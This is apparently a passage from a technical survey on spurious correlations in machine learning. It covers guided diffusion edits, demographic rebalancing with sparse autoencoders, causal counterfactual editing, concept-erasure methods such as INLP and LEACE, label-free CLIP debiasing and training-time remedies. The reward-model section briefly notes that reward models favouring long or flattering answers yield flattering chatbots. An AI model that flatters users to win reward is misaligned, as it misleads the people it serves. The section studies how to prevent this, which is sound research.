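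$$\epsilon_{\text{DCFG}} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \omega_{\text{aff}}\,(\epsilon_{\text{aff}} - \epsilon_\varnothing) + \omega_{\text{inv}}\,(\epsilon_{\text{inv}} - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{aff}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{inv}}$ are the network's predictions when it receives only one of the groups. A small separate network encodes each attribute into its own block of $\mathbf{c}$, so the system can leave out the other group by filling its blocks with zeros. The training objective stays the same.

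The researchers tested this on photographs of faces, mammograms and chest X-rays. The table gives the AUC for the edited attribute and for one attribute that should have stayed the same. The separate weights were 3 for the affected group and 1.2 for the invariant group.

| Edit | Attribute measured | ω = 1 | ω = 3 for all | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile (faces) | Smile | 86.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
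| | Youth | 78.6 | 90.3 | 77.6 |
| Youth (faces) | Youth | 62.3 | 77.7 | 87.6 |
| | Gender | 95.7 | 99.9 | 90.0 |
| Breast density (mammograms) | Density | 63.4 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| | Circular skin markers | 92.9 | 98.2 | 91.6 |
| Pleural effusion (chest X-rays) | Effusion | 80.8 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| | Race | 78.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 |

Separate weights made the edits slightly stronger than a single weight did, and mostly kept the other attributes near their starting level. After a smile edit with a single weight, the youth classifier had an AUC of 90.3%, compared with only 82.8% on real faces, so people's ages had become easier to recognise than in real photographs. On mammograms, editing only breast density with a single large weight made extra circular skin markers appear.

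Separate guidance weights also made edits easier to undo. Xia and colleagues added or removed a smile, reversed the edit and compared the result with the original. On a pixel scale of −1 to 1, the average error was 0.263 with a single weight of 3 and 0.177 with separate weights. It was 0.113 with no extra guidance, so strong guidance still made edits harder to undo.

The age edit on faces went less well, since the AUC for gender fell from 95.7% to 90.0%. Being young and being male are negatively correlated in this dataset (−0.33). The researchers considered this a dataset bias and treated the two attributes as independent, but the network was trained on the biased photographs. When given only "old", it can also predict features that often occur with old age in the training data, such as a male face. Separate weights prevent the exaggeration of unchanged attributes, but they don't disentangle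 age from the attributes the network has learned to associate with it.

A larger $\omega_{\text{inv}}$ can counteract this, but it weakens the edit. With $\omega_{\text{aff}}$ at 2.5, raising $\omega_{\text{inv}}$ from 1.0 to 1.5 turned a 9.8-point drop in the gender AUC into a rise of 0.7, but reduced the gain for youth from 22.8 points to 16.2. Raising it to 2.5 brought the amplification back. Finding the best pair of weights takes trial and error.

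*CLEAR* (2026) concerns a different conflict, which arises when a separate classifier guides the edit. The classifier pushes the image towards a new label while the generator pushes it towards a natural picture, and these directions can be opposed. Part of the classifier's push may still be useful, so the method adjusts it component by component instead of discarding it. The method also aims to keep other regions unchanged, which protects a background but would not keep a face from looking more male as it ages, because both changes affect the same region.

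### Changing the demographic balance of a diffusion model

Sometimes the aim is to change how often an attribute appears across all of a model's images. For example, a diffusion model trained on CelebA photographs generates about twice as many women as men. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) developed DiffLens, which shifts this balance by adjusting a few internal features.

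DiffLens starts with a sparse autoencoder. Shi and colleagues trained it on the activations $\mathbf{h}$ in the narrowest layer of the denoising network, where earlier researchers had found directions for visual attributes. The autoencoder converts them into a much longer list of features $\mathbf{s}$, keeps the $k$ largest, sets the others to zero and reconstructs the activations:

$$\mathbf{s} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

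The next step is to find the features that matter for gender, age or race. A small classifier $F$ estimates from $\mathbf{s}$ the probability that the image will show, say, a man. The researchers then calculate each feature's contribution to this estimate with integrated gradients, the method that Darbinyan and colleagues applied to pixels:

$$S(s_i) = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\mathbf{s}' + \alpha(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{s}')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

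The formula adds up how strongly the estimate responds to feature $i$ as the features move from a baseline $\mathbf{s}'$ to their actual values. Shi and colleagues sum these scores over 1,000 generated images for each attribute and call the features with the highest totals "bias features". While the model generates new images, they either multiply each bias feature by a number $\beta$ or add $\beta$ to it. The decoder turns the adjusted features back into activations, which the model uses to continue generating the image. Varying $\beta$ can shift the output from almost all women to almost all men.

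They tested DiffLens on P2, the model trained on CelebA photographs, and on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The Stable Diffusion results are averages over prompts for four occupations. Imbalance is the distance between the groups' actual shares and equal shares, so a split of 66 to 34 scores 0.226. Image quality is measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and reference images. A lower FID means better quality.

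| Model | Attribute | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | Gender | 0.226 | 0.002 | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| P2 | Age | 0.592 | 0.401 | 33.4 | 31.7 |
| P2 | Race | 0.718 | 0.447 | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 120.1 | 112.8 |
| Stable Diffusion | Age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 120.1 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | Race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 120.1 | 119.9 |

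Gender became almost perfectly balanced in both models without a loss of quality. Race remained far from balanced, and competing methods did better on race, with an imbalance of 0.317 on P2 and 0.175 on Stable Diffusion. For gender on P2, a simpler method that adds one learned vector to the activations scored just as well, with an imbalance of 0.003 and an FID of 29.9, but Shi and colleagues object that some of its images contain visible flaws.

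Both parts of DiffLens contribute to the result. Selecting features by activation size instead of by their contribution to the classifier's estimate raised the gender imbalance on P2 to 0.303, worse than in the unmodified model. Selecting by contribution and adjusting the original neurons instead of sparse features lowered the imbalance to 0.072, but it worsened the FID to 41.7. The edited images also resembled the originals less, with a CLIP similarity of 0.86 compared with 0.95 for the full method. This is evidence that adjusting sparse features has fewer side effects than adjusting neurons.

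The bias features are still not purely about gender. They included short hair and moustaches, but also a face turned to the side, which contributed to both age and gender because it was common in pictures of older men. Adjusting that feature to balance the sexes can therefore also change the pose and the apparent age. The imbalance score would miss such a change because it counts one attribute at a time. For example, a model could generate equal numbers of men and women but still put glasses mainly on the men.

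### Which linked changes are wanted?

A correct edit sometimes changes other attributes too. If someone moves the lamp in a picture, the shadows it casts should also move. A causal graph shows which attributes should change by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effects. Editing an attribute should change its direct and indirect effects and leave all other attributes alone, however strongly they correlate with it in the training data.

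Calculating the new values takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the greyness of a person's hair is 0.01 times their age plus a personal term $u$. For a 30-year-old with a greyness of 0.4, abduction infers from the photograph that $u = 0.1$. Action sets the age to 70. Prediction recalculates the greyness with the same $u$, which gives 0.8. If the graph has no arrow from age to gender, gender keeps its old value.

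Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, apply these steps to whole images. In the abduction step, they infer a noise map and a semantic code, which together serve as $u$. They keep both fixed while changing the attributes, so the code helps preserve the person's identity. In their work on faces, they treat smiling as a cause of an open mouth, so a smile edit that opens the mouth is correct, while one that removes hair or glasses is an error.

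Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representation Learning through Causal Intervention for Controllable Image Editing*, use causal structure when learning the representation itself. They argue that most editing methods don't account for correlations between attributes in the training data, so they learn biased representations that cause unintended changes. Their diffusion-based editor, CIDiffuser, separates out the high-level semantic part of an image's representation and represents the attributes with a structural causal model (a causal graph with a formula for each effect).

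Leaving out causal links can make edits less accurate. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds a causal graph to a text-to-image diffusion model. On simple pictures of a pendulum and its shadow, its edits had larger errors when the model did not recalculate the effects of the edited attribute. For faces, the graph covers age, gender, beards and baldness, and a further step confines the edit to the relevant parts of the picture, which let the model change a person's gender without changing the hairstyle. DiffLens instead adjusts short hair as one of the features that make up gender. Hair length follows from social convention, so users have to decide whether they want that convention in the picture, and neither choice is a technical mistake.

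The graph has to come from outside the training data, and researchers sometimes simplify it on purpose. When testing decoupled guidance, Xia and colleagues left out the link between smiling and an open mouth so they could attribute any side effect to the guidance. Their graph for chest X-rays includes an arrow from age to disease, so making a patient older can properly add an effusion, but changing the patient's sex should not.

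Whether glasses that appear when a face is aged count as an error depends on how age and glasses are assumed to be related. Shen and colleagues expected the two to be independent, so they treated the glasses as an error. But eyesight declines with age, and a causal graph with an arrow from age to glasses would make some of them correct. An age edit that puts glasses on everybody would still be wrong, because whether someone needs glasses at 70 also depends on the person.

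## Does projecting out a spurious attribute leave the useful information intact?

Someone who wants a classifier to ignore the background does not have to edit any pictures. They can delete the background from the vectors that the classifier receives, usually by projection. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the background, projection replaces each vector $z$ with

$$z' = z - (v^\top z)\,v$$

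This sets the component along $v$ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. For a subspace spanned by several directions at right angles to each other, the formula becomes $z' = z - VV^\top z$, where the columns of $V$ are those directions.

Projection loses nothing useful if $v$ is the true background direction and is orthogonal to the bird direction. In practice, people have to estimate $v$ from data in which the background and the bird are correlated, and the estimate tends to tilt towards the bird direction. Projection then removes some information about the bird and leaves some about the background, and both errors grow with the correlation.

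### Nullspace projection and LEACE

The repeated projection that Joshi and colleagues used on word overlap is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the spurious attribute, then projects out the direction given by the classifier's weights. The rounds end when no such classifier can predict the attribute better than guessing.

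LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", needs only one step. Its starting point is a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). A linear classifier can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the attribute. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the attribute and every coordinate. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by mean squared distance:

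$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the data, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with the attribute after whitening, and $W^+$ undoes the rescaling. If the attribute has only two values, $P$ projects onto a single direction.

### The tilted direction

A small example shows what happens to the target. Suppose bird and background each have the value 1 or −1, equally often, and lie on separate axes at right angles, so a waterbird on land is the point (1, −1). Their correlation is 0.9, which means they match in 95% of the photographs.

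Among photographs with water, the background averages 1 and the bird averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The group's mean is (0.9, 1), and the mean for land is (−0.9, −1). The difference between the means therefore points along (0.9, 1), although the true background direction is (0, 1). Projecting out the tilted direction removes a share of the bird direction's squared length equal to the squared cosine between the two:

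$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 1^2} = \frac{0.81}{1.81} \approx 0.45$$

The projection also leaves 45% of the background direction's squared length. It reduces each photograph to one coordinate, (bird − 0.9 × background) / 1.35.

| Group | Share of photographs | Bird axis before | Remaining coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 1 | 0.07 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 1 | 1.41 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | −1 | −1.41 |
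| Landbird on land | 47.5% | −1 | −0.07 |

The sign still gives the type of bird, but the projection has reduced the distance between the two common groups from 2 on the bird axis to only 0.15. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each axis is enough to mix them up. With that noise, the bird axis alone would identify over 99.9% of the birds. After the projection, a threshold at zero identifies about 60% of the birds in the common groups and nearly all of those in the rare groups. A biased classifier normally fails on the rare groups, so this reversal is a useful symptom of a tilted projection.

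LEACE has the same problem. In the noise-free example it turns each point into (bird − 0.9 × background, 0), which is the coordinate the right-angled projection keeps, on a different scale. It moves the points less, by a mean squared distance of 1.81 versus 1.90, because the line they land on can be chosen to minimize that distance. But *LEACE* proves that any linear transformation that makes the averages equal must send the direction (0.9, 1) to zero. In two dimensions, every such transformation therefore keeps either this one coordinate or nothing.

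The remedy is to rebalance the data used for the estimate. If all four groups are weighted equally, the means for water and land are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the projection leaves the bird axis unchanged. Darbinyan and colleagues rebalanced their autoencoder's training set for the same purpose. Equal weighting requires labels for both attributes and at least some photographs of every combination.

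### What the linear guarantee covers

After the projection, the remaining coordinate averages zero for both water and land, so the example satisfies LEACE's guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the background. Yet without noise, reading a positive value as "water" is right 95% of the time.

The explanation is that the theorem covers convex losses, such as the cross-entropy used to train classifiers, but not accuracy. These losses penalise a bad miss much more than a near miss, and the few waterbirds on land lie so far out that no linear classifier achieves a lower loss than a constant guess. Accuracy counts all misses equally. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* about the AUC, which the theorem also does not cover. They add that the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit LEACE, and that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the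 attribute. In the table, the four groups have four different values, so a nonlinear classifier could identify the background every time.

The attribute can also remain readable within each class. Among waterbirds alone, the coordinate is 0.07 for water backgrounds and 1.41 for land backgrounds, so a simple threshold can separate them. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage. They prove that if two binary attributes are associated, a representation can hide one from linear classifiers both overall and within each class of the other only if it loses all linear information about that other attribute.

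Suppose that the background in the bird photographs is hidden within each type of bird. The average vector then depends only on the type of bird, and is $m_W$ for waterbirds and $m_L$ for landbirds. Photographs with water average $0.95\,m_W + 0.05\,m_L$, and photographs with land average $0.05\,m_W + 0.95\,m_L$. The difference is $0.9\,(m_W - m_L)$. Hiding the background across all the photographs requires this difference to be zero, but then $m_W = m_L$, and no linear classifier can learn to tell the birds apart either.

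For a bird classifier, the goal should therefore be to remove only the information about the background that the bird does not already supply. Even a perfect bird detector reveals the background 95% of the time because waterbirds are usually on water, and this does not harm the classification.

He and colleagues adapted LEACE to this goal by making the averages equal within each class. Their version, TC-LEACE, needs labels for both attributes. In the bird example, the difference between the water and land averages within each type of bird lies exactly along (0, 1), so TC-LEACE would remove the background and leave the information about the bird unchanged.

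The experiments test a privacy problem in which a hospital wants to share image vectors for one diagnosis without revealing anything else. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, an attacker using the vectors was worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the vectors looked safe. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis (conditional leakage). TC-LEACE restored most of the accuracy that a linear classifier for the diagnosis had lost under LEACE, and its conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, conditional leakage also survived LEACE in all four image models, and TC-LEACE helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated.

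### Why a perfect classifier can still give the wrong direction

INLP uses a classifier's weights instead of a difference between averages. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the classifier may still use information about the bird, even if the background axis alone gives perfect accuracy and bird and background have entirely separate dimensions.

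The argument concerns the margin, the distance from a classifier's boundary to the nearest training example. Some classifiers maximise the margin directly, and under mild conditions ordinary logistic training approaches the same solution if it runs long enough. Suppose the typical photographs have faint backgrounds, at 0.5 or −0.5 on the background axis, while the few mismatched ones have vivid backgrounds, at 2 or −2. All the photographs are still at 1 or −1 on the bird axis. A classifier that uses only the background axis separates water backgrounds from land backgrounds perfectly, with a margin of 0.5.

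Tilting the classifier's direction to (0.6, 0.8) gives a waterbird on faint water a score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and a landbird on vivid water a score of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1. This doubles the margin, so training favors the tilted direction even though accuracy was already perfect. Bird type only has to predict the background among the examples nearest the boundary for this to happen, not across the whole dataset.

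Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) changes the bird coordinate to 0.64 × bird − 0.48 × background. A classifier that was unbiased because it used only the bird coordinate now also responds to the background. For a new photograph of a waterbird on vivid water, at (1, 2), the score is 0.64 − 0.96 = −0.32, so the classifier wrongly labels it "landbird".

Further rounds of projection do not fix this, because the bird and the background are now mixed in the same coordinates. Kumar and colleagues show that projecting out each new direction also shortens the vectors, so enough rounds can delete everything.

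To test this on language models, they first trained "clean" classifiers on examples with only one value of the spurious attribute. Such a classifier gains nothing from using the attribute, so a good removal method should not change its predictions. They then applied INLP, using data with different degrees of correlation, and kept the classifier's weights fixed.

| Data | Target | Attribute to remove |
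|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentences (MultiNLI) | Contradiction or not | Words such as "no" and "never" |
| Tweets (PAN16) | Mentions another user or not | Author's gender |
| Tweets (AAE) | Positive or negative sentiment | Author's race |
| Artificial sentences | Contains a number word or not | Length of the sentence |

On the artificial sentences, accuracy eventually fell to the 50% expected from guessing, and it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. On the sentence pairs, INLP reduced the classifier to guessing at every degree of correlation except zero. When the attributes were correlated, accuracy on both sets of tweets ended below 60%.

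Stopping early is the usual precaution, but it can leave the classifier more biased than before. In one test on the artificial sentences, where the two labels agreed in 80% of the examples, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points when accuracy began to drop. That shift was larger than before any removal, which is the mixing the theory predicts.

Because the classifier's weights were fixed, retraining might have recovered some of the early losses. In the bird example, the sign of the remaining coordinate still identifies the bird. But retraining cannot restore information that the projections have deleted.

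The results also weaken a common test of whether a model uses an attribute, which is to remove the attribute with INLP and see whether accuracy falls. Accuracy fell even for classifiers that did not use the attribute.

Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains a network so that the main classifier succeeds while a second classifier fails to detect the attribute. The method reduced the dependence on negation words without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the tweets. On the artificial sentences, it introduced a dependence that ordinary training had not produced. The second classifier's accuracy did not reliably indicate whether removal had worked, because it stays above chance as long as the target predicts the attribute.

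The proofs assume a fixed representation with separate dimensions for the two attributes, which real networks may not have. The experiments drop these assumptions and show the same failures. However, the argument depends on the attributes being correlated. When they were uncorrelated, INLP did far less damage on the sentence pairs.

### Estimating both subspaces together

If the estimated background direction tilts towards the bird direction, one remedy is to estimate both directions together. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) does this by jointly fitting two logistic regressions, one for each attribute, with their weight vectors constrained to be at right angles. The two vectors would otherwise tilt towards each other, but under the constraint one can do so only by pushing the other away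 from its own axis.

An attribute may span several directions, so the method uses two nested loops. The inner loop finds directions for the target and projects them out until none are left. The outer loop then finds a spurious direction in what remains, which should contain no target information. The method restores the target directions, removes the spurious one, and starts again.

Two statistical tests determine when to stop removing directions. A direction counts as spurious only if it predicts the spurious attribute better than guessing and better than it predicts the target. INLP uses only the first test, so it keeps removing directions that mainly encode the target, as long as they also predict the background better than guessing.

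Holstege and colleagues compared their method with INLP, LEACE, adversarial removal and RLACE, which trains a projection to stop a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. They trained on data where the spurious attribute was correlated with the label and measured accuracy on data where it was not. Their method outperformed the others on artificial data, Waterbirds and CelebA, especially when the correlation was strong. It was also the only one that left a clean language model's accuracy intact in a version of Kumar and colleagues' test.

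The pattern of the tilted direction also appears in the comparison on real photographs. After INLP, LEACE or RLACE, classifiers did much worse on the common groups, such as landbirds on land, than on the rare ones. In one example, the classifier misclassified a waterbird as a landbird after INLP, and a heatmap showed that it had used the water. On the artificial data, where the true features were known, LEACE had removed part of the target feature and left information about the spurious one.

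One weakness of the method is that it assumes the directions for the two attributes are at right angles. This is hard to check because correlations in the data skew the estimated directions. For example, some of the overlap that Shen and colleagues measured between "older" and "male" may have come from how they estimated the directions. Holstege and colleagues argue, however, that a large representation usually contains enough directions at right angles to predict both attributes, even if the full subspaces overlap.

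Holstege and colleagues' method was no better than LEACE or RLACE on pairs of sentences with added exclamation marks. They suspect that training had made the two attributes overlap in the language model's vectors. Accuracy on the artificial data and the photographs also declined as the correlation grew, though less than with the other methods. They attribute this to estimation noise, which is plausible because a strong correlation leaves few examples that distinguish the two attributes. The method also needs labels for both attributes on every training example. Anyone who has those labels could instead give the rare groups more weight during training, and Holstege and colleagues describe their results only as competitive with such methods.

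### Removal without labels for each image

Three recent methods need no labels for individual images because they use CLIP, which places images and texts in the same vector space. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing its vector with those of descriptions such as "a waterbird" and "a landbird". The methods can also compare an internal direction with the words "water background", which gives them a source of information about the attribute other than the correlated photographs.

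Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, present a method called DIAL. Its user supplies the names of the spurious attribute's values, such as "male" and "female". CLIP itself sorts the images into those that show the attribute $a$ and those that do not, and a sparse autoencoder breaks each image's vector down into features. Each feature $j$ then gets the score

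$$S_j = \big(\text{mean activation with } a - \text{mean activation without } a\big) \times \cos(f_j, e_a)$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's direction and $e_a$ is CLIP's vector for the attribute's name. The first factor has the same weakness as a difference between group means, since a feature for webbed feet is also more active in pictures with water. The cosine should reduce the score of such a feature, because its direction is less similar to the words for the background.

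DIAL subtracts all or part of each vector's component in the subspace spanned by the highest-scoring features. It does this only for suspicious images, meaning those that lie far from the centre of the class CLIP assigned them or disagree with their nearest neighbours. Projecting out the subspace worked better than setting the features' activations to zero. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that projection also removes related features that the score missed, but warn that it can damage useful features with similar directions.

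A variant called DIAL+ does not need the names. It switches off one feature at a time and selects the features that most often change CLIP's prediction on the suspicious images. This does not guarantee that the selected features are spurious. With a smaller version of CLIP on Waterbirds, DIAL raised worst-group accuracy from 41.4% to 52.8%, but DIAL+ raised it only to 42.3%.

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the sparse autoencoder with a statistical decomposition. They compute the main directions of variation in CLIP's image vectors and rotate them with Varimax, a classical method that seeks axes on which most images have values near zero and a few have large ones. The rotated directions were easier to interpret than the unrotated ones, which mixed unrelated themes such as screws and knitwear.

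To find the background directions in Waterbirds, the method compares each of 50 rotated directions with sentences of the form "A {bird} with a {background} background". A direction counts as spurious if its best-matching sentences share a background but name different birds. Setting the coefficients of spurious directions to zero and rebuilding the vectors from the rest raised worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the vectors without removing anything gave 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from the removal. On CelebA, with eyeglasses as the spurious attribute for hair colour, removal added only 0.2 points to the worst-group accuracy of the rebuilt vectors.

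Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, change the model's weights instead of its output vectors. CLIP's image network contains attention heads, components that copy information from one part of the image representation to another. A matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what each head copies, and singular value decomposition splits it into separate channels:

$$W_{VO} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

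The head reads along the direction $u_i$ and writes along $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The last four layers of the model have 4,096 such channels. A program describes each writing direction with five terms from ConceptNet, a public database of over a million concepts. The language model GPT-5-mini then rates from 1 to 5 how closely these terms relate to backgrounds or locations. Gentile and colleagues set $\sigma_i$ to zero for any channel rated 3 or more.

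On Waterbirds, removing the selected channels raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of channels at random lowered it to 45.1%, so the choice of channels mattered. Removing whole attention heads, as an earlier method does, gave 68.0%.

The table compares the methods on Waterbirds, using the larger version of CLIP for DIAL and DIAL+.

| Method | What the user must supply | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
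|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | Names of the backgrounds, a trained sparse autoencoder | 83.7% → 82.6% | 31.9% → 68.7% |
| DIAL+ | A trained sparse autoencoder | 83.7% → 82.3% | 31.9% → 69.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Images, sentences that name birds and backgrounds | 84.8% → 89.6% | 38.1% → 60.7% |
| Gentile and colleagues | A list of concepts, an instruction to look for backgrounds | 73.5% → 82.7% | 47.9% → 70.6% |

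The gains are not directly comparable because the starting points differ so much. The DIAL and Gentile et al. evaluations both used a CLIP model of the same size, trained on the same images, yet their unmodified models differ by 16 points in the worst group. The choice of class descriptions and test images can affect these figures.

None of the methods lowers average accuracy much on this dataset, and two raise it. CLIP did not learn its associations from the Waterbirds training set, and many of the test photographs show birds on the wrong background, so ignoring the background corrects more answers than it makes wrong. In a test set where 95% of the backgrounds matched, the same removal could lower average accuracy.

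Labels still help where they exist. In Yalavarthi and colleagues' comparison, a method called TIE, which receives the background label of every image, reached 78.8% accuracy in the worst group, about 10 points above DIAL, and 84.1% on average. But DIAL did better than TIE on CelebA and on a set of skin-lesion photographs, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 68.4% and left the average almost unchanged. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, DIAL raised worst-group accuracy by only 3.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points.

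Label-free methods can also rely on prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues designed a separate way of finding spurious directions for each dataset. DIAL chooses its settings automatically, but from ranges that Yalavarthi and colleagues adjusted to the dataset and the model. Gentile and colleagues describe their method as data-free, yet they use the average vector of a large image collection to align images with text. They also decide, in their instruction to the language model, that backgrounds are unwanted. Once the edit is in the weights, it applies to every image and every task, so anyone who needs the backgrounds has to use the original model.

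## Can training keep a model from relying on a spurious attribute?

By the time a representation is finished, the model may have mixed the spurious attribute with useful ones, so some remedies act during training instead. They face the same difficulty as methods for detecting spurious dimensions. The spurious attribute predicts the label in the training data, so training on the labels alone does not keep the model from relying on it. These remedies therefore need extra information or an assumption about how spurious attributes differ from useful ones.

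| Remedy | Extra information | What it changes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired and labelled examples | A few hundred images that vary one attribute at a time | A VAE's latent space | Someone can produce such images |
| Measured proxy | A measurement of the spurious attribute | A VAE's latent space | The useful attributes are independent of the proxy |
| Divided latent space | None | Which dimensions the classifier receives | The spurious attribute is simple and predictive |
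| Targeted noise | None | The classifier's sensitivity | Spurious dimensions correlate most with the label |
| Synthetic images | A pretrained image generator | The training data | The generator can draw the missing combinations |
| Generative classifier | None | The training objective | The target attribute matches the label most consistently |
| Gradient projection | None | The updates to the weights | The spurious attribute produces the strongest consistent gradient |

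### A few hundred labelled examples

Shao and colleagues taught a VAE to draw digits in unfamiliar colours using 600 extra examples, which covered one row and one column of the ten-by-ten grid of shapes and colours. The VAE has a separate block of latent dimensions $Z_i$ for each attribute $S_i$ and is trained with two additional losses.

The pairing loss uses two images that share one attribute while everything else varies, such as a red 3 and a red 8:

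$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z_i - Z_i')^2\big]$$

Here $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$ are the colour blocks of the two images. The loss penalises any difference between them, which discourages the colour block from responding to shape. But a block with the same value for every image would also satisfy it, without encoding colour at all. The classification loss rules this out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = \lambda_2\, R(S_i, Z_i) - \lambda_3\, R'(S_i, Z_{\setminus i})$$

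$R$ is the error of a classifier that predicts colour from the colour block, and $R'$ is the error of one that predicts colour from all the other dimensions, $Z_{\setminus i}$. Training the VAE lowers $R$ and raises $R'$, so information about colour moves into the colour block.

Shao and colleagues prove that the best solution leaves no trace of colour elsewhere, since any trace would allow a lower $R'$. The proof requires a second classifier that can find every trace. In the experiments both classifiers were linear, so the penalty could have missed nonlinear traces.

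The independent prior then corrects the generator. Träuble and colleagues showed that a disentangled model with such a prior cannot reproduce a correlation in its training data. They treated this as an obstacle to disentanglement, but here it is the desired result. Once shape and colour have separate blocks, drawing a random value for each produces every pairing, including those absent from the data.

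The representation also helped classifiers. Shao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images where each shape had one colour, then tested them on different pairings of shape and colour. With their VAE, accuracy reached 100% in the best runs. But all three of their datasets contained simple images, and they simulated the human feedback with a program that could change one attribute at will. Träuble and colleagues' training on image pairs needs similar control over the data but no labels.

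### Measuring the spurious attribute

When nobody can vary one attribute at a time, measuring the spurious attribute may be enough to train a model not to rely on it. This is often the case for reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers train language models to score well on them, so a reward model that gives higher scores to long or flattering answers will produce a long-winded or flattering chatbot.

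Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, worked out when the data determine which attributes a reward model should use. They assume that two groups of latent variables generate the text. The spurious group, $Z_S$, depends on a measured proxy $S$, such as answer length. The other group, $Z_C$, is independent of $S$.

They prove in their first theorem that $Z_C$ can be recovered as a block if $S$ takes at least two values and influences $Z_S$ enough that the probability of any event that depends on $Z_S$ differs between some two of those values. The recovered block holds the same information as $Z_C$, but its individual dimensions may mix those of $Z_C$. This is enough for a reward model that uses the whole block.

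The definition of $Z_C$ limits what the theorem guarantees. If longer answers really are more accurate, accuracy depends on length and falls outside $Z_C$. In Waterbirds, the bird itself would count as spurious if the background were the proxy.

Ng and colleagues tested the approach with a VAE that penalises dependence between $Z_C$ and $S$. In one experiment, they inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." so that it usually accompanied the correct answer in training but did so less reliably in the tests. Their reward model's lowest accuracy across the tests was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a second experiment, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Their model's lowest accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. Their model no longer failed systematically, but its lowest accuracy was not far above the 50% expected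 from guessing.

A second theorem applies when nobody has measured the spurious attribute. It requires many labellers whose preferences are linear in the latent variables and differ enough to span the whole latent space. Every labeller must value all the useful attributes, and no spurious attribute may influence every labeller. If one labeller likes long answers and another likes flattery, only the attributes they share remain, but length would also remain if everyone liked long answers. Ng and colleagues did not test this version.

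### Letting part of the latent space absorb the shortcut

A training method with no information about the spurious attribute can try to exploit how readily models learn it. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) argue in *Chroma-VAE* that a typical shortcut takes little information to encode and predicts the label well. They added a small blue patch to 90% of the photographs of blond people and trained a classifier for hair colour. A decoder trained on the classifier's hidden layer reproduced the patch sharply but the faces poorly, so the layer had mainly encoded the patch.

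Chroma-VAE divides the latent vector into two parts, $z = (z_1, z_2)$. The decoder uses both parts to reconstruct the image, while a classifier trained at the same time receives only $z_1$. The classification loss leads the encoder to store the shortcut in $z_1$, and the reconstruction loss leads it to store most of the remaining information in $z_2$. The researchers then freeze the encoder, discard the first classifier and train a second one on $z_2$.

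Researchers used Colored MNIST to test whether training can keep a model from relying on colour, the spurious attribute. In this dataset, the label matches the digit's shape in 75% of cases and its colour in 90%. In the second test, the link between colour and label is reversed.

| Classifier | Usual colours | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| Classifier on all of a VAE's latent dimensions | 89.0% | 13.2% |
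| Classifier on $z_1$ | 89.0% | 14.5% |
| Classifier on $z_2$ | 72.5% | 72.4% |

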